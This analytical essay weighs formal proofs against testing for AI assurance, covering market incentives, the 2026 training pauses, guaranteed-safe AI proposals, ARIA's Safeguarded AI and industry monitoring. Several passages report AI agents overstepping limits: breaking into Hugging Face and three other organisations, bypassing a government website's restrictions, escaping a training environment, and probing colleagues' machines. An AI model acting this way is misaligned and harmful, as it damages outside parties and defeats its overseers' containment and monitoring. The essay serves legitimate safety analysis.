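A rival explanation is that many proofs would return more than they cost, but engineers don't know this or find the tools too unpleasant to use. Brooker and Desai partly support this, naming the steep learning curve and the need for specialist knowledge as the main barriers. They add that many tools remain academic and lack friendly interfaces. Universities rarely teach even the basics. Many Amazon engineers struggled with TLA+, the mathematical language used for DynamoDB, so the company also adopted P, a language closer to ordinary programming.

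Dodds replies that engineers mostly weigh costs and benefits sensibly, at least for their own systems. Learning a difficult tool is one of the costs. The two sides hardly disagree here, since a better interface would bring a project closer to breaking even, just as a lower price would. But Dodds suspects it may be easier to raise the benefit by building tools that solve a problem the client already has.

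There is disagreement about whether firms judge these costs and returns correctly. The Amazon engineer who started the company's work with TLA+ had at first ignored formal methods because of a widespread belief that they suited only tiny problems and gave a very low return. That belief was wrong for checking designs, and engineers at every level got useful results within two or three weeks. Amazon had therefore been passing up a good investment. Its experience is weaker evidence about full proofs of code, which even Amazon reserves for critical components.

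Dodds's evidence has the opposite limitation because it excludes firms that never thought of calling him, which until 2011 might have included Amazon's cloud engineers. The firms on his sales calls had heard of formal verification and were interested enough to ask for a price, so ignorance of the method can't explain why they turned it down.

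## The view that the market rewards speed over assurance

The firms on Dodds's sales calls compared the price of a proof with the benefit to themselves. A firm can do this sum correctly and still verify less than society would want. Buyers can't see assurance, so they won't pay for it. Much of the harm from a failure falls on other people, and a firm that delays a release to check it may lose customers to its rivals. Carchidi, in *Performance (Not) Guaranteed*, takes this commercial view of AI. He argues that developers used to hold a system back until they could guarantee its performance, but now release models without guarantees and pursue new abilities instead. (Carchidi also doubts that machine learning alone can provide such guarantees.)

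### Buyers who can't tell good products from bad

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described how a market can fail when sellers know more than buyers. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* applied the idea to software security in 2001, using Akerlof's example of used cars. Suppose a town has 100 good cars for sale, worth $3,000 each, and 100 bad ones ("lemons"), worth $1,000 each. Buyers can't tell which is which, so they offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only lemons are left on the market. When buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000 and nobody sells a good car, even though some buyers would pay $3,000 for one.

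The retailer could face the same problem with two vendors of customer-service agents. One has spent months checking its agent's permissions and charges more to cover the cost. Both vendors give good demonstrations and promise privacy on their websites, so the retailer buys the cheaper agent. The careful vendor then has to absorb the cost or stop checking.

This argument assumes that vendors know how good their own products are. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) objects that sellers of security are as ignorant as buyers. It cites a survey in which nearly all the companies rated their security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. The survey covered companies that use security products, so it shows little about the firms that sell them. But AI developers do sometimes misjudge their own systems.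 *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had underestimated what a model could do, and so had no monitoring on it when it broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

If sellers can't tell which products are good either, they don't know which ones to withdraw, so good products don't disappear in the way Akerlof described. But sellers still have little reason to improve their products. Suppose a carmaker could turn a car worth $1,000 into one worth $3,000 with $500 of extra work. Society would gain $1,500, but if buyers pay the same for both cars, the carmaker loses $500.

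Outside evaluation is the usual remedy, but Anderson found that it had its own bad incentives. Under an older American scheme, the government evaluated the products it was going to rely on, whereas under the Common Criteria the vendor pays the evaluator and can look for one that asks fewer questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations and thought the scheme had worked badly in all of them, though one would expect to find failures among disputed cases.

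A formal proof should help here because the buyer doesn't have to trust the evaluator. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) points out that in August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems in mathematics and computer science, with proofs that anyone can download and check in minutes. A software buyer would also have to know that the theorem states the right property and describes the code on sale. Buyers of Cryspen's encryption library would have struggled to find this out.

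### Harm that falls on other people

Anderson's best evidence about incentives comes from cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, but in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security.

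People also spend less on security when somebody else benefits. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that a computer owner might pay $100 for software that protects the machine from attack, but probably wouldn't pay even $1 to stop attackers from using the machine against Amazon or Microsoft.

AI developers have already harmed outsiders. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. According to Taylor, Hugging Face had noticed and stopped the break-in five days before OpenAI realised its own tests were responsible. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) lists other cases. An OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government website for health statistics in June, and the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen individual patients'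 records. Anthropic's agents hacked three organisations. Several of these incidents happened during testing, so the people affected weren't customers who could have asked for better safeguards or switched to another developer.

An invented example shows how this affects a firm's decision. A developer has finished a product and could verify it before release. Verification would cost $2 million and delay the launch by eight weeks, at $1 million a week, so the total cost is $10 million. It would cut the chance of a serious failure from 5% to 1%. A failure would do $500 million of harm, of which the firm would bear $100 million through lost sales, repairs and lawsuits. The expected gains are:

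Firm: (5% − 1%) × $100 million = $4 million

Society: (5% − 1%) × $500 million = $20 million

Verification would cost the firm $10 million and gain it only $4 million, so the firm releases the product unverified, even though verification would have gained society $20 million.

| Change to the example | Cost to the firm | Gain to the firm | Does verification pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10m | $4m | No |
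| Verification work is free, but still takes eight weeks | $8m | $4m | No |
| Delay falls to two weeks | $4m | $4m | Breaks even |
| Firm bears $250m of the harm | $10m | $10m | Breaks even |
| Buyers pay $6m more for a verified product | $10m | $10m | Breaks even |
| Every rival also waits eight weeks | Close to $2m | $4m | Yes |

In the second row, the delay costs four times as much as the work, so cheaper proofs alone are unlikely to solve the problem. The last row is based on the assumption that the delay is expensive mainly because customers go to rivals.

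Delay can also hurt society, because customers go without a useful product for eight weeks. Some of the firm's $8 million loss is not a loss to society, since rivals gain the sales. But if the delay costs customers and the firm together more than $18 million, society is better off with the unverified product. A developer of a medical tool could reasonably make this argument. The firm will also see no benefit in verification if it wrongly believes that the chance of failure is already 1%, even if it would have to pay for all of the harm.

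If the firm in the example had to pay for the full $500 million of harm, it would look for the cheapest way to reduce the risk, which might be more tests or a stricter permission check rather than a formal proof. The argument therefore explains why firms might buy too little assurance of any kind, but not why they choose tests over proofs.

### When checking costs more than doing the work

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect AI to make this problem worse. In their model, the cost of having an AI agent do a task keeps falling as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of checking the agent's work falls much less, because it depends on the time of people with enough experience to recognise a mistake.

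For example, if a junior lawyer drafts a contract for $2,000 and a senior lawyer checks it for $400, skipping the check saves a sixth of the total. If an agent drafts the contract for $1, the same check makes up almost the whole bill, and a firm that skips it can charge far less than its competitors.

Catalini and colleagues think ease of checking explains which AI products sold first. Chatbots, image generators and tools that write short pieces of code produce results that a user can check in seconds. Agents that carry out long tasks are harder to check, but competition still pushes firms to deploy them. Deploying them unchecked becomes "privately rational", since the firm keeps the savings while other people bear part of the risk. The agents then produce work that scores well on the firm's measures but isn't what anyone wanted.

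They also expect experienced checkers to become scarcer, because people learn to spot mistakes by doing junior work, which firms automate first. Having one AI system check another is cheaper than using human checkers, but both systems may miss the same errors, which gives the firm false confidence. The teams Pan and colleagues interviewed reduced this risk by having people review some of the answers too.

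These predictions come from a theoretical model and depend heavily on the assumption that human time limits checking. Proof assistants are an exception to that assumption, since they can check a formal proof with no human effort once someone has settled the specification. Catalini and colleagues are also more hopeful about the market than their account of competition suggests. They think firms that learn to verify AI work well will have an advantage that competitors find hard to copy.

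### Time pressure at AI companies

Anderson thought the pressure to release software early came from how software markets work. A program becomes more useful as more people use it, and switching to another is expensive, so the first product to become popular can dominate for years. This makes it rational to follow what he called the Microsoft philosophy of "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3".

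AI models probably lock customers in less than Windows did, because a retailer can often connect its agent to a different model. This makes being first less valuable in the long run, but it also lets customers leave sooner if a developer falls behind.

The best-known evidence of time pressure is an April 2025 Financial Times report that cited eight people familiar with the matter. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the report said that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to assess its models, and that the testing had become less thorough. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers of GPT-4 had been given six months, while some testers of newer models had less than a week. The word "reckless" came from someone who was testing OpenAI's models at the time.

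When a reporter asked about the story, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to its newly updated Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the new version no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Pointing to the framework doesn't answer the criticism, because having rules for judging test results doesn't show that a few days of testing are enough to produce reliable results.

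However, the number of days is only a rough measure of testing. Automated tests can be done quickly, and Apollo Research completed thousands of runs on GPT-6 Astra in three days, but people still need time to invent new attacks and understand strange results.

People inside the industry also describe the pressure. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". The signatories and Amodei had a reason to stress the pressure, because they were arguing for a slowdown, but they are also well placed to know about it.

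### The pauses of 2026

If competition punished every delay severely, leading developers would never slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026.

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training in which a model is rewarded for good results) on models meant for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. "We temporarily slowed the pace of scaling," it wrote, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), to give its monitoring, alignment and security time to meet its standards. OpenAI also introduced monitoring that adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. This may be better evidence of commitment than the pause, because the cost is ongoing.

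Despite the pause, OpenAI released Astra 16 days later. Liu Xiaojie (刘晓洁, 2026) reported in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said new models were still coming soon and the slowdown would affect later releases.

OpenAI paused a second time after a research model got out of a restricted training environment on September 20. It stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. It resumed on October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. It also decided to abandon the involved model's training run and start again.

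Both of OpenAI's pauses came after its models had escaped, so they don't show that it would slow down purely as a precaution. Anthropic's delay is a better test, because Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30, he announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety-related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

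The delay will probably do little to slow AI progress, partly because Anthropic's other research continues. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The group expects a larger effect from a different commitment, which is to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next. If Anthropic kept this up, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

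These forecasts don't show how much assurance Anthropic will gain in six weeks or how much money it will lose. The postponed model isn't on sale yet and current products are unaffected, so any loss of sales would come later. Amodei also announced that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This pause is closer to the invented example and could reduce sales right away, but it is too recent to show how many customers will go elsewhere.

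The pauses therefore disprove the claim that competition makes slowing down impossible, but they are consistent with the weaker claim that firms slow down less than society would want. The companies said they would use the time for monitoring, security and alignment, so the pauses are not evidence that firms will wait for formal proofs.

Outsiders have trouble judging a pause, just as they have trouble judging a product. Liu quotes online commenters who asked what evidence users would see that OpenAI had met its own standards. One suspected that "paused for safety" might become a convenient excuse for a disappointing training run. Liu's report appeared on the same day as news that OpenAI's investors were unhappy with its growth. OpenAI's revenue had risen 18% in a quarter to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic had reported more than $11.5 billion.

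Slowing down would cost each firm less if its rivals did the same. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman discussed a joint pause with OpenAI's staff in September, though agreement looked difficult. On September 12, after Amodei called for companies to slow down together, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed. Six days later, paying subscribers sued the four companies, claiming that an agreement to slow down breaks antitrust law and makes their subscriptions less valuable. Huamani reports that they don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Slowing down alone costs a company more, so if the subscribers win, companies will find it harder to escape competitive pressure.

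### Whether reputation already rewards reliability

Amodei responds to this pessimism by arguing that competition can also spread good practices. Anthropic asks recruits who joined because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei writes that almost every time a few recruits have done so, those companies have become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and considers it powerful, but also accepts that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real". Because this is an executive's favorable account of their own company's strategy, it needs outside evidence.

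One test of this view is whether customers leave after a serious failure. In September 2026, less than two months after news of the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because heavy use of Astra was straining its computers. The attack had clearly not caused a collapse in demand, though some customers may have left and demand might have been higher without it. But few ChatGPT subscribers had suffered from the attack, so most had little personal reason to leave.

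Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to a Reuters report quoted in Parekh (2026), in *AI*. This is some evidence against the idea that investors always punish caution, but it covers only one morning. Part of the rise may also have been a recovery, since the shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before.

Large business customers do react to some risks. Nvidia, Palantir and the consulting firm Booz Allen restricted their use of Anthropic's products because of data fears, according to a headline The Information ran with Weinberg's *AI’s ‘Pacing’ Obsession Misses Real Political Problem*. Their own data was at stake, and they are big enough for a supplier to care about losing them. The retailer also has its own data at stake, but it is not big enough for a supplier to care about losing it, and its shoppers may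 never find out that its agent leaked their addresses.

Reputation works best when customers can see a failure and know who caused it. Intel's Pentium bug met both conditions, since anyone with a faulty chip could repeat the wrong division. Even then, customers may reward fame more than quality. Anderson observed that managers often buy products they know to be inferior from big-name suppliers, because they are less likely to lose their jobs if something goes wrong. In the invented example, the $100 million the firm would lose in a failure already includes damage to its reputation. That damage would have to be $150 million greater for reputation alone to make verification worthwhile.

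Taylor, who runs an AI company and helped set up the US government's AI testing centre, thinks the government could use its purchasing to change what the market rewards. Federal agencies could require each AI system they buy to come with evidence of which limits were checked, by what method and with how much uncertainty. Taylor credits a similar requirement, the FIPS 140 standard, with creating the market for trustworthy cryptographic modules. A retailer could benefit too, because a vendor that had produced the evidence for a federal agency could show it to smaller customers at little extra cost.

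## The academic case for mathematical guarantees

*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organised, argues that AI companies give safety a lower priority because it is hard to turn into revenue, and that this makes it a good subject for publicly funded academics. Some of these academics want high-stakes AI systems, such as those that drive cars or control laboratory equipment, to come with mathematical proofs of safety.

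### Verified AI

In 2016 Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry proposed "verified AI", meaning AI systems with strong, ideally provable, assurance that they meet mathematical requirements. Formal verification needs a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove, all of which are hard to write down for AI.

Their main example is a car with automatic emergency braking. A camera films the road, a neural network identifies objects, and a controller applies the brakes. To prove that the car will keep a safe distance from everything around it, engineers need a model of what other road users might do. If the model allows them to do anything, a crash is always possible, and the verifier reports failures that no braking system could prevent. But a model that is too restrictive leaves real dangers out of the proof.

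The network causes further trouble. Nobody has an exact definition of a pedestrian, so nobody can write a specification for recognising one.

Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the whole car's behaviour first. Engineers can define a safe distance without defining a pedestrian, then work backwards to find which of the network's mistakes could cause a crash. Failing to see someone ten metres ahead matters a great deal, but mistaking a parked van for a lorry probably doesn't. This approach is one of 15 principles, three for each of five challenges.

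| Challenge | Difficulty with AI | Proposed principles |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling the environment | Engineers can't foresee everything the system will meet | Combine probabilities with worst-case ranges; identify the assumptions a proof needs and monitor them in use; learn models of human behaviour from data |
| Writing the specification | Many tasks have no exact definition | Specify the whole system first; combine pass-or-fail rules with scores; infer specifications from data |
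| Modelling the trained network | Networks have millions of parameters and vast numbers of possible inputs | Simplify networks automatically; use explanations of their outputs; vary meaningful features, such as the time of day, instead of pixels |
| Building verification tools | Questions involve probabilities and continuous motion | Generate data under formal constraints; calculate quantities as well as yes-or-no answers; verify parts separately and combine the results |
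| Designing systems to be correct | Most verification starts after training | Train networks to meet a specification; keep learning inside a safe range; switch to a verified backup when necessary |

Seshia and colleagues accept that no proof will cover every environment, so a backup is important. A car could check the proof's assumptions as it drives and switch to a simpler, verified controller when an assumption fails.

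### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) extended these ideas to far more powerful systems. Seshia was one of its 17 authors, many of whom worry that advanced AI could escape human control. They argue that testing can't give enough confidence that this won't happen, partly because a capable system might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. They compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

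A guaranteed safe system has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the chance that it won't. Nobody needs to understand how the AI works internally, as long as the verifier can check what it produces.

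This proposal differs from most work on neural-network verifiers by including a world model. Those verifiers prove that certain inputs lead to certain outputs. Whether a medical chatbot's advice harms someone depends on what happens after the output, so a proof about harm must also cover how the advice affects the patient.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof that people can read and check themselves. Standardised tests are at level 2, and automated searches for failures are at levels 4 and 5. Dalrymple and colleagues want at least level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much it has left unchecked. A level 9 verifier gives a sound limit on the probability of failure.

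Such a limit can allow for errors in the world model. Suppose the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and the verifier has proved that a plan stays safe in the model for *n* steps. The plan will then stay safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If a world model has an independent 0.1% chance of error at each step, the chance that it makes no errors is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. An agent that works alone for a long time therefore needs an extremely accurate world model or frequent fresh checks.

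### A DNA synthesiser that refuses listed pathogens

One of the paper's narrower examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The paper gives no design, so the details here are invented. The machine makes DNA by joining four chemical units (A, C, G and T) in the order a customer requests.

The world model covers the machine but not the human body. A customer submits a string of letters, and a control program either rejects it or has the machine make exactly that string. The specification forbids any molecule containing a 50-letter stretch from the genome of a listed virus.

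There are about 10³⁰ possible stretches of 50 letters, far too many to test. But the control program only has to compare letters 1 to 50 with the list, then letters 2 to 51, and so on, and reject the order if it finds a match. The verifier must prove that the program makes each comparison correctly and finishes them all before the chemistry starts. Both are properties of ordinary code, and they hold whether a person or an AI placed the order.

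Hardware can still fail. Suppose engineers can show that, for each order, the chance of a fault letting a forbidden order through is at most one in a billion. If the machine handles 10,000 orders a year, the chance of any violation that year is at most one in 100,000.

This guarantee doesn't cover dangerous sequences missing from the list, or sequences that someone assembles elsewhere from permitted pieces. Steve Omohundro, another of the paper's authors, has since described a stricter machine that makes only sequences a biosafety board has approved. It would also block unlisted pathogens, but researchers would have to wait for approval of any new sequence.

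Dalrymple and colleagues also propose something much more ambitious, an AI agent that could verify for any sequence that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. That would require a model of how molecules cause disease.

### Why the author of a proof doesn't matter

A buyer can check a proof without trusting the seller. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that this would hold even if a hostile AI more intelligent than any human wrote the proof. Every step in a formal proof must follow a fixed rule, so a simple program can check it, and a correct checker won't accept a false theorem, however persuasive the AI is. The checker for Metamath, one system for writing such proofs, is only 300 lines of Python.

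Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write both the software and the proof, "but not the proof-checker". The idea builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in 1998. A program comes with a proof that it obeys certain rules, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro want secure hardware to enforce this, so that an AI chip would not run any program without a suitable proof.

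They doubt that engineers could easily verify large neural networks, so they would use networks mainly to discover useful methods, then have AI translate those methods into ordinary code. This is probably the most speculative part of their plan. They admit that an AI may need roughly human-level intelligence to explain its own skills in code, and that by then it might be too late. They propose instead that another AI study the network from outside.

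They also argue that proof is the only path to controllable AI of this kind. A computer has a finite number of states, so if it has a certain safety property, a proof of that property exists. If no proof exists, the system has a flaw, and a powerful AI may find it. But the proof for a safe system might be too long for anyone to find, so failing to find one is a reason for caution but doesn't establish that there is a flaw. Omohundro later made the more moderate claim that a complex system without a proof is very likely to be unsafe.

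### What academic research rewards

Academics also have professional reasons to like proofs. A precise property gives them a theorem to prove and publish. If their tool is sound, other researchers can rely on its results, and a shared benchmark lets rival groups compare their tools on speed and the size of network they can handle. They can do this without a customer, and a small network is often enough for a paper.

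These incentives also influence which properties academics study. *Science of Safe AI* argues that many robustness methods deal with narrow, artificial threats. In computer vision, researchers often consider only tiny changes to pixels, which are easy to define mathematically, while real cameras face rain and fog. The report calls for richer specification languages and for benchmarks that cover safety in many settings.

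For their February 2026 systematic review, *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa searched four digital libraries for work published between 2020 and June 2025. They found 916 papers and kept 46 that applied formal methods directly to machine learning and reported experiments.

Sixteen of the 46 studies concern controllers or decision-making policies for machines such as cars and aircraft. Another five concern networks that interpret images. In one study, researchers examined a network that tells an aircraft to climb or descend to avoid a collision. They divided the possible flight situations into small blocks, calculated the safe commands for each, and checked whether the network always chose one of them. This produced a map of where the network was provably safe and where it might not be. Other studies proved that small changes to an image couldn't alter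 a network's answer, or that raising one input could only push the output in one direction.

Only one study concerned chatbots. It used a runtime monitor outside the chatbot to check that each conversation followed a set pattern. The monitor relied on software that turned the customer's words into structured data, such as the type of request. Newcomb and Ochoa note that not every chatbot produces such data and identify large language models as a gap in the research.

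The review also found that researchers mostly used small or medium-sized networks and often didn't validate their methods in the real world. Only seven of the 46 papers explicitly discussed their limitations, and six more did so partially. The review left out cybersecurity and the verification of AI-written code, so it can't show how much academic work would help with the retailer's permission check. But it suggests that a firm selling a chatbot could apply little of this literature directly.

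### Objections from the physical world

Andrew Dickson argues that proofs won't give strong protection against the most serious AI threats any time soon. His main objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, whereas harm happens in the physical world. For example, NASA engineers verified software on the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. This ruled out certain software failures but didn't guarantee a safe landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

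Dickson also thinks that the most worrying threats are too complex to model. To predict exactly how a new virus would affect someone, scientists would have to simulate the virus and a whole human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect model, they would lack the measurements to start it. A Google project that mapped one-millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

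Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this. They acknowledge that even perfect knowledge of physics couldn't show whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells, which scientists would have to estimate from data. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They add that if AI can plan well enough to be dangerous, accurate enough models of the world must be possible. This last reply is weaker, because an attacker needs to predict only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might try. An AI's own model of the world might also be impossible for people to check.

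Omohundro has answered similar criticism by pointing out that engineers can choose designs that are easy to model, as chipmakers do when they follow design rules that keep circuits predictable. He would put a "gatekeeper" between the AI and the equipment it controls, and let the AI act only when it supplies a proof that the action meets the specification. The DNA machine doesn't need a simulation of the body because people have already decided which sequences to allow or refuse.

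This reply answers Dickson's objections about modelling and data for narrow properties, but not for open-ended ones. An agent that judges whether any new DNA sequence is dangerous would still need much of the missing biology. Dickson's example of misinformation is even harder, because a true statement can mislead people, and a chatbot's developer can't know who will read its answer. Faster AI-written proofs wouldn't help until somebody could state the property to be proved.

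Dickson also argues that proofs of safe physical behaviour would be so valuable that, if they were practical, some would already exist. No drone comes with a proof that it can't hurt anyone. The absence of such proofs is a good reason to doubt anyone who promises one soon, but it is weaker evidence that they are impossible. Firms can skip worthwhile verification when buyers can't recognise it, and Amazon's engineers ignored formal methods for years before finding them useful.

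Buyers of ordinary software already struggle to tell whether a proof describes the code they are sold. Dickson sees the same problem with physical machines and, even more so, with chatbots that run on remote servers. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann accepts that outsiders need good reason to believe a proof concerns the actual system. Ammann, who also worked on the 2024 paper, hopes that cryptography and secure hardware can help but considers the problem unsolved.

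Some academics who share the concern about testing doubt the proposals for guaranteed safe AI. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call these proposals "speculative". They would trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler, conventionally engineered guards. In practice this is close to Omohundro's gatekeeper, though their guards wouldn't always need a proof from the AI. They warn that guards are harder to build when they must perceive the world. For example, a guard that stops a self-driving car from hitting a cyclist has to recognise the cyclist, and probably needs AI to do it.

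The retailer's permission check is a gatekeeper of the easier kind, because it doesn't have to understand the conversation.

### Where Safeguarded AI stands in late 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is putting these ideas into practice through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme running from mid-2024 to late 2027. Dalrymple launched it to show that advanced AI could work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as electricity grids and supply chains. It was also meant to build international agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

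ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has since changed direction. Dalrymple's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that ARIA abruptly cancelled a competition to fund a specialist machine-learning team because general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the skills the team was meant to develop. ARIA moved the competition's £18 million to open-source tools that help people and AI agents write specifications and proofs. It later dropped a second round of funding for physical applications. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes that timely agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

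The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, eight projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. Their targets include code that runs on millions of Android phones and other devices, as well as systems that contain AI agents. A further call offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, with a deadline of October 31, 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

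ARIA has good reason to expect progress. In an earlier American military research programme, verified software that included the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a helicopter that could carry a crew. The main difficulty was the amount of labour verification took, which AI might now reduce.

Safeguarded AI has thus moved from the physical world towards software, where Dickson's objections are weakest. ARIA attributes this to rapid AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, not to a failed attempt at modelling, so the change doesn't show that Dickson was right. The earlier physical projects may provide better evidence, since ARIA is letting them finish. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate. It is now working with companies to test AI tools based on the models.

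## The industrial case for testing and argued safety

Developers of commercial AI mostly work in the opposite order to the researchers at Safeguarded AI. They build a model first, then watch how it behaves and fix what goes wrong. They reason that nobody can write down in advance everything an open-ended system might do, so they have to observe it. Millions of users will also run into failures that no engineer would have thought to rule out.

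Safety engineers agree with part of this. In the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US committee studied cars, medical robots and power grids that rely on machine learning. It did not focus on chatbots, and its evidence stops at the end of 2024. The committee notes that a trained component has only its training examples instead of the written specification that an ordinary component has. The trained component's reliability also depends on assumptions that engineers can't check before deployment, such as the assumption that the training data varied in every way that will matter. Thomas Dietterich, a committee member, therefore wants an "outer loop" around such systems, as Frueh (2025) reports in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*. The loop would detect when a system encounters something new, and people would then collect more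 data, retrain the system and check it again.

### How developers test, release and repair

Developers begin with evaluations, which determine how much protection a model needs. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires that, before release, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches "Critical" capability also needs them during development. A group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and can recommend release, more tests or stronger protection, but OpenAI's leadership decides. Two days before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model was its first to reach Critical for cybersecurity and would need stronger safeguards.

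Other developers have similar rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features their policies share, including conditions for halting development and timetables for evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment.

These evaluations are better at finding abilities than at finding their limits. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed, and METR could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities without writing harder tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic.

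A developer can then widen access in stages. OpenAI now requires one review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. Its frontier models have no live internet access during training, and it uses its strongest models to continually test the containment for weaknesses. A central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Releasing a new version in stages can limit the harm it does. Suppose a new version of a chatbot makes a harmful mistake in 3 of every 10,000 conversations, and the product handles a million conversations a day. If everyone gets the new version at once, about 300 conversations go wrong on the first day. If only 1% of users get it, about three go wrong, and there is a 95% chance that at least one does. A developer that notices the mistake and fixes it before the wider release can spare the other users.

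The developer has to notice failures. Users quickly report a crash, but they can't report a leak they never see. The first few failures must also be tolerable, because the developer learns about the fault from them. Three rude replies are tolerable, but three break-ins at other companies are not.

Monitors can catch some of the failures that users don't report. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations from internal use in which a model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. One missed case involved behaviour that an engineer would be unlikely to list in a specification: the model noticed that a resource had disappeared, explored its user's other machines without a good reason, and tried unsuccessfully to get into some that belonged to other employees.

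Repairs can be quick as well. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had got into three organisations' systems. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it described the changes it had already made. It blamed poor operational security and two tendencies in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both tendencies in earlier system cards but had not prevented the harm.

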